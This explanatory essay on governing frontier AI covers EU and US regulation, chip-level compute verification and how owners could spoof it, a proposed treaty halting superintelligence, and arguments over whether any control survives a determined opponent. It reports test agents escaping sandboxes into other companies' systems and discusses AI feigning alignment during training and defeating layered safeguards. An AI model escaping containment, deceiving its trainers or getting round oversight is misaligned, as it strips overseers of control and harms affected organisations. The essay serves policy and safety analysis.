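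Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, the law applies only after containment has failed. Companies may still dispute that reading in court.

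So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems.

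Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had no overall picture, partly because companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand information as the foundation of the whole enforcement system. But companies cannot hand over information they don't have. Virkkunen's account is therefore a good argument for the AI Office to start testing models itself.

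Companies can show they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories write a risk report on each of their most capable models, usually bring in outside evaluators, and report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning about it. Their security plans must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers. Each company decides which other adversaries it expects, so a company that doesn't expect to face a state can plan for much less than RAND's highest security level.

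Fines may not change this calculation much. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion could gain €1 billion by hiding a fault in a model, and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering it. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion, so the expected fine is at most €300 million. Raising the chance of discovery to 80% would raise that maximum to €1.2 billion, which is more than the gain. This is another reason why a regulator's technical ability matters as much as its legal penalties.

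### The White House accord and American law

President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, one-page accord on 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four layers of control. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

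| What a regulator needs | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can include weights, code and whatever staff can reach | No right of access for the government |
| Its own means of checking | Independent experts, with company logging switched off if necessary | An auditor that the company hires |
| Authority to halt | Over models on the EU market, but doubtful during testing | None |
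| Expert staff | A scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser | Left to companies and their auditors |

On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore have no common standard to audit against for the first month.

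State legislatures have imposed actual duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the auditors, and Crowell & Moring describe the state's new laws as creating a process to validate them. This matters because an audit is worth little if a company can choose an incompetent or compliant auditor. But these laws mainly help officials learn about a dangerous model, and officials also need the power to stop it.

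Congress has considered supplying that power. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The version introduced in July would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her revised version would also add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

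None of this is law yet. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and lawmakers have proposed measures ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that divided government makes the outcome uncertain.

The administration is considering mandatory incident reports. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has 120 days from early October to make recommendations. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. This is a clear principle of liability, but it falls short of a guarantee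 because it assigns blame only after the harm has occurred.

### How a chip could report on its own use

A government can't rely on a rival's word that it is keeping an agreement, just as a regulator can't rely on a company's. It could try to check the rival's hardware instead, because training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Engineers could build a reporting system into each chip, using digital signatures like those used to approve rules in Governable AI.

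1. The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip and keeps a register of the matching public keys. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it. The signature identifies the chip, and the new number each time prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its controlling software and signs that too. The inspector compares the hash with that of the approved version.
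3. As the chip runs, it counts its operations and records how much data it exchanges with other chips. It signs these measurements, so nobody can alter them on the way to the inspector without her noticing.
4. The chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence, which is a signed message allowing it a certain number of operations. When the chip has used them up, it slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

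The measurements can help distinguish training from ordinary use. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data constantly, whereas a model can answer customers' questions on much smaller groups of chips. An inspector could therefore look for unusually large groups without reading the data, which may be a commercial or military secret.

The system stops by default when its licence expires, so the regulator mainly has to decide how long the licence should last. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and averages half that speed. A licence for 10^21 operations would last about 23 days. A licence for a tenth as many would stop a dangerous training run much sooner, but it would also leave a hospital only about two days to fix a failed connection to the licensing office.

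### Why the owner of a chip can cheat

These mechanisms assume that the chip is intact, much as Governable AI assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically. That assumption is hard to defend when a state suspected of cheating owns the chips. It can take them to a laboratory, study them for years and destroy as many as it needs. If it extracted one chip's private key, it could use another computer to send inspectors false reports of compliance in that chip's name. The signatures would be valid, because a signature shows only that the signer had the key.

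Manufacturers can make chips that erase their keys when someone opens them, and inspectors can add seals that show damage. Both measures make cheating slower and more expensive, but nobody has shown that either will defeat a well-funded state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) says that signed remote reports are still at an early stage, and that an owner whose chips are in an unknown place could decline to install the reporting software.

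Inspectors with access to the chips can do much better. Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips and tampered with 1% of them. Inspectors who examine 300 chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, if they can recognise the tampering. But this method cannot find chips that the state never declared. Inspectors need to know where the chips are before they can rely on the chips to report their own use.

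Governments already find this difficult. In November the US Commerce Department put restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that it had investigated on suspicion of smuggling advanced chips to China. It also issued a rule about Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Location tracking can miss such use, because a chip can report its correct location while a customer in another country uses it. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia will now require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, and lawmakers want to add the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips, to the annual defence bill.

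Small leaks could matter. By May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If sellers delivered that many and 1% went missing, the missing chips could together perform 10^24 operations in under three days, at the speed assumed above. Several capable models of 2025 were trained with close to that many operations.

### A proposed agreement to halt superintelligence

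Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented their agreement at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. They think learning how could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join, partly for access to AI infrastructure and partly under the threat of sanctions.

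The agreement would limit the number of operations anyone may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | What the agreement would require |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Nothing |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Nobody may do it |

The upper limit is strict enough to have forbidden the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is a hundred times higher than this limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low.

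To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips, so it could allow more uses with fewer visits.

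At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group that small could not break the upper limit quickly. The lower limit is easier to evade, because the same chips would pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks.

Limits on chips would also weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years, training a model that once took 10^24 operations would take only about 1.2 × 10^22, and the 16 chips could do it in 18 days. The agreement therefore also bans some research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.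 Scher and colleagues concede it is hard to predict how well the agreement's checks would work.

Scher and colleagues state their main assumptions. The agreement works only while advanced AI requires many specialised chips, and an approach that needed far fewer would defeat it. It also has to begin before anyone has trained a system that is dangerous to run, since controls on training don't stop people from using an existing model. This second assumption looks weaker than it did when they wrote in 2025, because agents under test have since broken into other companies' systems. Those agents were far from superintelligent, but the incidents suggest that an agreement made now might also have to control how people use models, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive.

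The agreement also depends on political will, which Scher and colleagues concede does not exist. In September the United States and China did not go nearly that far, and Trump has said that regulation shouldn't stifle AI, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as countries have often done in arms control.

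*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal from If Anyone Builds It, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, which is why such agreements measure chips rather than intelligence. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as does the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues.

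### Objections to the agreement

Critics worry most that an organisation that tracks every large computer, approves training runs and watches researchers could use the same powers against political opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement a private company would probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. They also propose narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. The comparison is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but less so to someone who thinks it is distant or impossible, because the surveillance would begin at once and the danger it is meant to prevent might never arrive.

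The American and Chinese governments could not share control of chip licences without some trust in each other, however the signing keys were arranged. If a licence required both governments' signatures, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, either could license a secret project. The coalition could let each government license chips on its own territory and have the other inspect them, but this would work only if the inspectors could detect cheating.

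Inspectors who can verify how a state uses its chips may also learn its military or commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks. Measurements that reveal only the scale of computing would help protect secrets, but they provide weaker evidence than reading the code, so states will have to decide how much to reveal in order to be believed.

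Countries outside the coalition could continue developing advanced AI alone. Scher and colleagues would deny them chips and chip-making equipment, then use diplomacy, sanctions and, if those failed, other means of disrupting the project. This would work better against a country that has to import its chips than against a member that leaves after building large data centres. A state that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in under six hours and 10^26 in about 23 days, and sanctions rarely work that fast. Destroying the chips in advance would give other countries perhaps a decade of warning, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, but it would also end the permitted uses of AI. They prefer to keep the chips and are optimistic that verification and a firm response would be enough. That optimism is hard to share when the country is a major nuclear power,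 because using force against it would be extremely dangerous.

The agreement would also mean giving up benefits. People could keep using today's models, and developers could still build safe specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but patients might wait decades for treatments that more capable AI could have found. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far higher than the risk societies accept from nuclear power. Many researchers would dispute the 10% figure. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave less. Weighing the lost benefits against the risk also requires an estimate of how much the agreement would reduce that risk. If development merely moved to secret sites, most of the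 danger could remain even though the benefits were lost.

### Who writes the rules

A technical system that enforces rules perfectly will also enforce bad ones, so it matters who writes them. In the United States, AI companies have a large part in writing them. The signatories of the White House accord are to meet regularly to set standards. The administration may also let industry leaders form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

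Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has pointed to its methods as a model. American brokers have a self-regulatory body, but the SEC generally has to approve its rules and can punish it. A similar body for AI companies, with no regulator above it, would leave them judging their own conduct. The companies may also hesitate to agree on strict standards without legal protection, because some people have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

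In its own draft rules, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that democratic processes should settle the main choices and that the federal government has expertise and classified intelligence that no company can match. The company published the blueprint in June, in the week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Companies know a great deal about their models, so legislators should listen to them. But whoever writes the first draft often decides which questions the others discuss, and a developer is unlikely to propose a rule that would stop its next model.

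The public can't correct rules it can't read. In August the US government was keeping its rulebook for frontier models private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Officials have good reason to hide particular test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them. They have much less reason to hide the standard a model must meet, or the name of the official who can waive it. Kerckhoffs's advice about ciphers also applies here, because rules that work only while an adversary doesn't know them offer little protection against a state with good spies.

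Most people would have less control over international rules. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. A small council could change the limits quickly, which is an advantage when algorithms improve threefold in a year. But unless the council chose to admit Brazil or Nigeria, their citizens would live under limits that their governments had no vote on. The coalition could let the council tighten a limit at once but require a wider vote to loosen it. The council could then stop a training run quickly without being able to permit one in secret.

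## Whether a determined opponent defeats any guarantee

Well-written rules and honest officials don't answer a more basic objection to any guarantee of human control, which is that a determined opponent will get past it in the end. The objection runs as follows:

1. The opponent can keep searching, and will eventually find any flaw there is.
2. Every real system has a flaw.
3. One success is enough, and its effects may be irreversible.
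4. No guarantee therefore survives a determined opponent.

The opponent may be a hostile AI, or people who attack the staff and machines that control an AI. If the first three statements are true of every system anyone could build, the conclusion follows. They are clearly true of many systems, so the dispute is about whether designers can build a system for which at least one of them is false.

### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

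Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, stated the objection most fully in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He observed that nobody had formally established that people can control AGI or superintelligence, and he collected arguments from several fields that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled". A journal published a later version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022). According to *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a summary by von Wendt and Ellen that keeps much of his wording, the later version goes further and concludes that no safe design for superintelligence exists, not just that researchers have failed to find one.

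Yampolskiy's argument about security is the closest to the one above. He holds that every safety method has vulnerabilities once it is precise enough to analyse. He adds that making AI safe amounts to perfectly securing all present and future devices and software, which he says is impossible. He also relies on Rice's theorem, but CSER, a Cambridge research centre, points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that people can still refuse to run programs they can't judge, and engineers can still design particular programs to be predictable.

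Another of Yampolskiy's arguments concerns contradictory orders. Suppose an AI must do exactly what people tell it, and someone tells it to disobey. Whether it obeys or disobeys that order, it fails to do as it was told. This shows that no machine can carry out every order people can put into words. It doesn't show that people can't limit or stop the machine, since a gate in front of a car's brakes works the same way whatever orders the AI has received. At the other extreme, people could let the AI decide everything, which would leave them with no control. Yampolskiy treats everything in between as a trade-off that guarantees neither control nor safety. A commenter on von Wendt and Ellen's summary objected that it gives no support for the claim that nothing in that large middle ground can work. That criticism is fair, although another reader thought the summary had picked some of the paper's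 weakest arguments and undersold its survey of impossibility results.

One of those results, from control theory, is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model it. But the enforcement module in Governable AI regulates a car, so it needs a model of the brakes and the road. The theorem would be a problem for steering the AI's reasoning, which the module never does.

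In a later podcast, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes about AI risk, sets out his premises that a guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance. The comparison overstates the case, because a law of physics forbids perpetual motion and no known law forbids a correct program. But his point about time is a good one, because a small risk that never falls adds up to a large one over a long enough period.

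The answer also depends on what "control" means. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control is unattainable, and defines it as full predictability of the AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. A bank can't predict what a burglar will try, but it may still keep him out of the vault. Governability doesn't require people to predict everything the AI does, though doing so would make the AI easier to govern.

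Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the control problem can be solved. That is a reasonable demand of a company that wants to build a superintelligence, because other people would bear much of the risk. But the demand doesn't show that control is impossible, and without a proof either way, the question is open.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 5,000 attempts it is over 99%. A safeguard that stops nearly every attempt can therefore still be almost certain to fail against an opponent who keeps trying.

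Operators can limit the number of attempts and respond to failed ones. If the system locks after ten failures, the opponent's chance of success is about 1%. If the operators instead have a 5% chance of noticing each failed attempt, and stop the opponent for good when they do, its chance of ever succeeding is about 2%, even with unlimited attempts. On each attempt, the opponent is about fifty times as likely to be caught as to succeed.

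These measures work only if someone can count the attempts and an operator responds to the alarm. An opponent who has copied the safeguard's software can practise on the copy in private.

The 63% figure also assumes that every attempt has an independent chance of success, which isn't true of all safeguards. Someone who guesses a trillion different values for a 256-bit key has about one chance in 10^65 of finding it. If a proof covers every command an AI can send, and its assumptions are true, none of a million attempts can succeed. If an assumption is false, the flaw was there from the start, and a well-informed opponent may need only one attempt.

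The adversary in the extreme threat model is as well informed as possible, so it already knows whether there is a flaw within its reach. If there is one, limits on attempts and alarms for failed attempts won't help, because its first attempt will succeed. These measures do protect against opponents who have to search for flaws, including every human attacker and every current AI.

### How strong an opponent to assume

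*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a work on AI and legal personality, warns lawyers that licences, liability and sanctions work only if the state can compel obedience, and that a true superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it. But if "superintelligence" means something that can neutralise any such attempt, a guarantee is impossible by definition and no design is worth examining. A discussion in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that debates about superintelligence include speculation about omniscient beings, and that it is an old problem whether people can know anything about the ways of such beings. If they can't, engineers have nothing definite to design against.

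To judge whether a determined opponent defeats any guarantee, we need to separate what the opponent knows from what it can do, because knowing everything about a locked valve doesn't open it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) divides an AI's power to affect the world into intelligence, knowledge and control. Intelligence is skill at choosing which ideas to test. Control is the set of actions the AI can carry out with its permissions, tools and access. An AI with perfect intelligence and knowledge but no means of acting or communicating would have almost no effect.

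The extreme threat model gives the AI the first two without limit and restricts only the third. A proof can then account for "unlimited intelligence" by covering any commands the AI might send, without describing how the AI thinks.

Assuming that an AI has unlimited intelligence makes sense only when people can list its possible actions. They can do this for commands to a motor, but it is much harder for an AI that talks to people, because nobody can list everything a conversation might lead to. Hardware presents a similar difficulty. An AI that understood physics better than its designers might know of effects they had not discovered, and a proof can't exclude effects that nobody has described. The assumption is therefore prudent and fairly easy to apply when the AI's connection to the world is small and closed. When the connection is open, every design tends to fail under the assumption,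 so it doesn't help engineers decide which design is better.

Developers can reasonably assume different opponents for different parts of a system. They can design the gate in front of dangerous machinery for the worst case, because it is small and a failure may be irreversible. RAND's categories of attacker are more useful for offices, networks and staff, whose security can't be proven. But the gate depends on the people who hold its keys, so a developer that mixes these assumptions can claim a guarantee for the whole system only against the weaker opponent.

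### What greater intelligence adds to a search

A less extreme question is how much faster a more intelligent opponent would find what it was looking for. Luuk built a simulation in which an agent improves its position by testing one idea after another. The agent's intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best idea available; otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)*r*.

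Suppose that 10% of the ideas are useful. An ordinary agent with β = 0.1 picks a useful one 19% of the time, and a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 does so 91% of the time, so it finds the next one 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two values of β. This limit comes from the way the model defines intelligence. Every test takes the same time whoever runs it, and a clever agent can't find a shortcut around testing.

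In a simulated software setting, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When Luuk made some steps wait for approval, that advantage fell to 2.8 times. The same delay slows the faster agent proportionally more because its original time was shorter. For example, if one agent needs 10 hours and another needs 86, adding 32 hours of compulsory waiting to both brings them to 42 and 118, a ratio of about 2.8.

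The simulation doesn't answer the objection by itself. Its approval steps take time, but the agent can't bypass them, and they never end in a refusal. Someone who thinks every gate has a flaw will reject the assumption that the agent can't bypass them. A smaller ratio also doesn't amount to safety, since both agents still reach the end. The protection comes from the 32 hours, provided somebody uses them to look at what the agent is doing. Luuk says the simulation illustrates his argument and isn't an empirical model of deployed AI systems.

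The result for physical work is more reassuring. When each test took 100 times as long, as laboratory experiments might, even an agent that always chose the best idea took about 95 times as long to finish. Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments, but not the time taken by physical processes such as cell growth.

### Whether every real system has a flaw

Luuk calls the second step of the objection the "universal exploitability premise", which is that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to mission-critical authority, and a superintelligent agent will find it. He concedes that if this is true, attempts to control such an agent are ultimately futile. But he argues that the premise doesn't follow from superintelligence. The agent must find the flaw, have the information and access needed to use it, and act before people respond. Whether it can do these things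 depends on the particular system. For example, it can't use a flaw in a program it has no way to reach.

The premise also depends on the system being "sufficiently complex," and it is a safe assumption for software as large as a 20-million-line operating system. At one bug per thousand lines, the low end of the usual range, that system has 20,000 bugs. If only one bug in 1,000 would let an intruder take over, there are 20 of those, and a team that found and removed 95% of them would still leave one.

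The assumption that every real system has a flaw is much less safe for the 7,500 verified lines of seL4 or the 300-line Metamath checker. The proof for seL4 rules out every departure from its specification, so it no longer makes sense to estimate its flaws from typical bugs per line. An opponent would have to look for a mistake in the specification or the proof's assumptions. There may be one, but claiming so is a conjecture about a particular piece of software that many people have examined, and past experience with large programs does little to support it.

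Small verified parts still depend, however, on processors, start-up code, sensors, safety rules and people with keys, whom nobody can verify. Yampolskiy's claim that AI safety requires perfect security everywhere is wrong about an AI that can act only through one small gate, but nearly right about an agent with a web browser, staff credentials and permission to write code for other systems. Designers therefore largely decide how much has to be flawless, and commercial products are moving towards agents with wider access.

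Two further arguments aim to show that proof can't help even in principle. The first, as von Wendt and Ellen summarize it, is that nobody can show that a non-deterministic system will always be safe. This is false as a general rule. A program that simulates a die roll is unpredictable, but one can easily prove that it never prints a 7. The second, recorded in *Why They Disagree*, is that a self-modifying AI can store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody can maintain a guarantee about its properties. This is a serious problem for a guarantee about the AI's own code. It matters less for a guarantee about a gate, because that guarantee holds regardless of what code sends the commands. However, the gate must cover everything the AI can write to, including storage.

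### Layers, and how they fail together

Developers often respond to the objection by adding layers of protection, so that one success isn't enough. If three layers each fail once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a million. But suppose all three also share a weakness, such as a common operating system, that lets one attempt in 1,000 through. The chance of failure is then about one in 1,000. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce it, while halving the number of attempts the weakness lets through would roughly halve it. A fourth layer that also failed once in 100 attempts but didn't share the weakness would cut the chance to about one in 100,000.

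The million-to-one figure also holds only if the opponent has to beat all the layers in a single attempt. If it can get through one layer, stay there and start work on the next, it needs about 100 attempts per layer.

| Situation | Average number of attempts before all three layers fail |
|---|---|
| The opponent must beat all three in the same attempt | 1,000,000 |
| The same, but a shared weakness lets through 1 attempt in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
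| The opponent can beat them one at a time and keep its progress | About 300 |

Layers of defense protect best when they have little in common and when a failed attempt sends the opponent back to the start. Operators can help by resetting the system often and restoring it from a clean copy.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods of aligning AI systems. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. To see which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compare seven methods with seven conditions in which a method might fail, including sudden jumps in ability and an AI that pretends to be aligned during training.

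The methods that are cheapest for companies to adopt share the most vulnerabilities. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all vulnerable to the same five conditions. The last two also share a sixth, collusion between AI systems. Six of the seven methods are vulnerable to an AI that draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training and applies them in new situations.

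These are judgements from reading the literature, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is also not entirely consistent, since they list iterated amplification in their table as not vulnerable to deception or collusion but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The general pattern is still plausible, because the cheap methods all adjust the same kind of model in similar ways. A developer that counts them as three separate layers is probably overestimating its protection. They don't count as protection under the extreme threat model, which assumes that alignment has already failed.

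### When a single success is final

The objection is most worrying where a failure can't be undone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that a superintelligence that escaped human control would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and that human life would probably not survive. If so, a long record of safe operation offers little reassurance, because nobody could learn from the first failure.

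Most safeguard failures wouldn't end in catastrophe. According to Luuk, a catastrophe would follow quickly only if the AI already had the necessary knowledge or gained it fast, turned that knowledge into control over something dangerous, and then misused it. Each step gives people another chance to intervene. Suppose that one breach in ten gives the AI control of dangerous equipment, and that people fail to stop one in ten of those in time. Then one breach in 100 ends in disaster. The steps may not be independent, though, since an AI clever enough to manage the first is more likely to manage the second.

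The steps can also happen almost at once. Luuk accepts that his proposed limits can't stop an AI that bypasses them before anyone responds and can immediately use whatever it then controls. His example is financial transfers at machine speed. His remedy is to require a physical step, such as turning a key, or approval from several people, so that a single success is less likely to be enough for the opponent. These safeguards take time and money every day, while their benefit is invisible until something goes wrong, so companies have a constant incentive to remove them.

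### What the events of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached other organisations' systems without authorisation. The agents were far from superintelligent, so the incidents reflect worse on the companies' defences. AI is also helping human attackers with their searches, as when Cathedral used AI agents against Anthropic's business systems. The first two steps of the objection look sound for systems as companies now build them.

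The incidents are much weaker evidence about what is possible. The companies relied on ordinary isolation and monitoring, so none of the incidents tested whether a small, formally verified gate would hold if all of the AI's actions had to pass through it. The companies could still halt their agents afterwards, so the incidents are also not examples of irreversible failure.

Gekker and colleagues write that governments, AI laboratories and large businesses have yet to adopt systematic, sustainable practices for securing AI. They list formal verification among the practices still to be established. Until developers have tried it on a serious scale, their past failures can't show whether it would work.

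### Accept the risk, restrict the AI, or do not build it

People who take the objection seriously disagree about what to do. Some would give up on certainty and aim to keep the risk low. Yampolskiy himself writes that people may never make AI completely safe but can make it safer in proportion to their efforts. Societies treat aircraft and medicines this way, and the approach suits harms that people can recover from, such as fraud or a power cut.

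It suits irreversible harm less well. Suppose ten developers each run a system with a 0.1% chance a year of causing an irreversible disaster. If the risks are independent and never fall, the chance of at least one disaster over a century (1,000 system-years) is again 63%. A yearly risk that sounds acceptable for one company can be far too high for the world. Nobody can measure the 0.1% either, because it depends on opponents that don't exist yet.

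A second conclusion is that AI systems should be restricted in what they may do. Luuk recommends that developers keep models in an advisory role by default and require explicit approval before a model can act on its own. He also wants policymakers to require hardware-backed approval for the most critical actions, and infrastructure operators to keep critical knowledge in separate compartments. The restrictions on action fit well with a guarantee, but compartmentalising knowledge can't support one under the extreme threat model, which assumes that the AI knows everything about the system. It would still slow weaker opponents. An advisory role also leaves people exposed to bad advice, which no gate can detect.

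Luuk rejects limits on intelligence itself. He argues that if an AI improves quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on its actions have time to work. This is a good argument against waiting until the AI is running to limit its intelligence, but a weaker one against deciding beforehand not to train a system above some level of ability. Luuk replies to that second proposal, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a deliberately weakened system would be less useful and somebody else would build the stronger one.

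That reply is about competition and leads to the third conclusion, that nobody should build superintelligence, at least for now. Yampolskiy wants people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, and Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement to halt development. This conclusion is hard to avoid if every control has a flaw that a superintelligence would find and the first failure would be final. Luuk says alignment would then be the only option left, but people could also decline to build the system.

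A ban on superintelligence would also face determined opponents. A state that wanted superintelligence could keep looking for ways to hide a project, every inspection system has gaps, and one secret success might be enough to defeat the ban. If this reasoning rules out every guarantee, it also rules out a guaranteed ban. Supporters can still argue that a ban offers better odds than trying to control a superintelligence, because its opponents would be people who need thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors are more likely to outwit them than a superintelligence. That advantage would shrink as better algorithms reduced the number of chips required.
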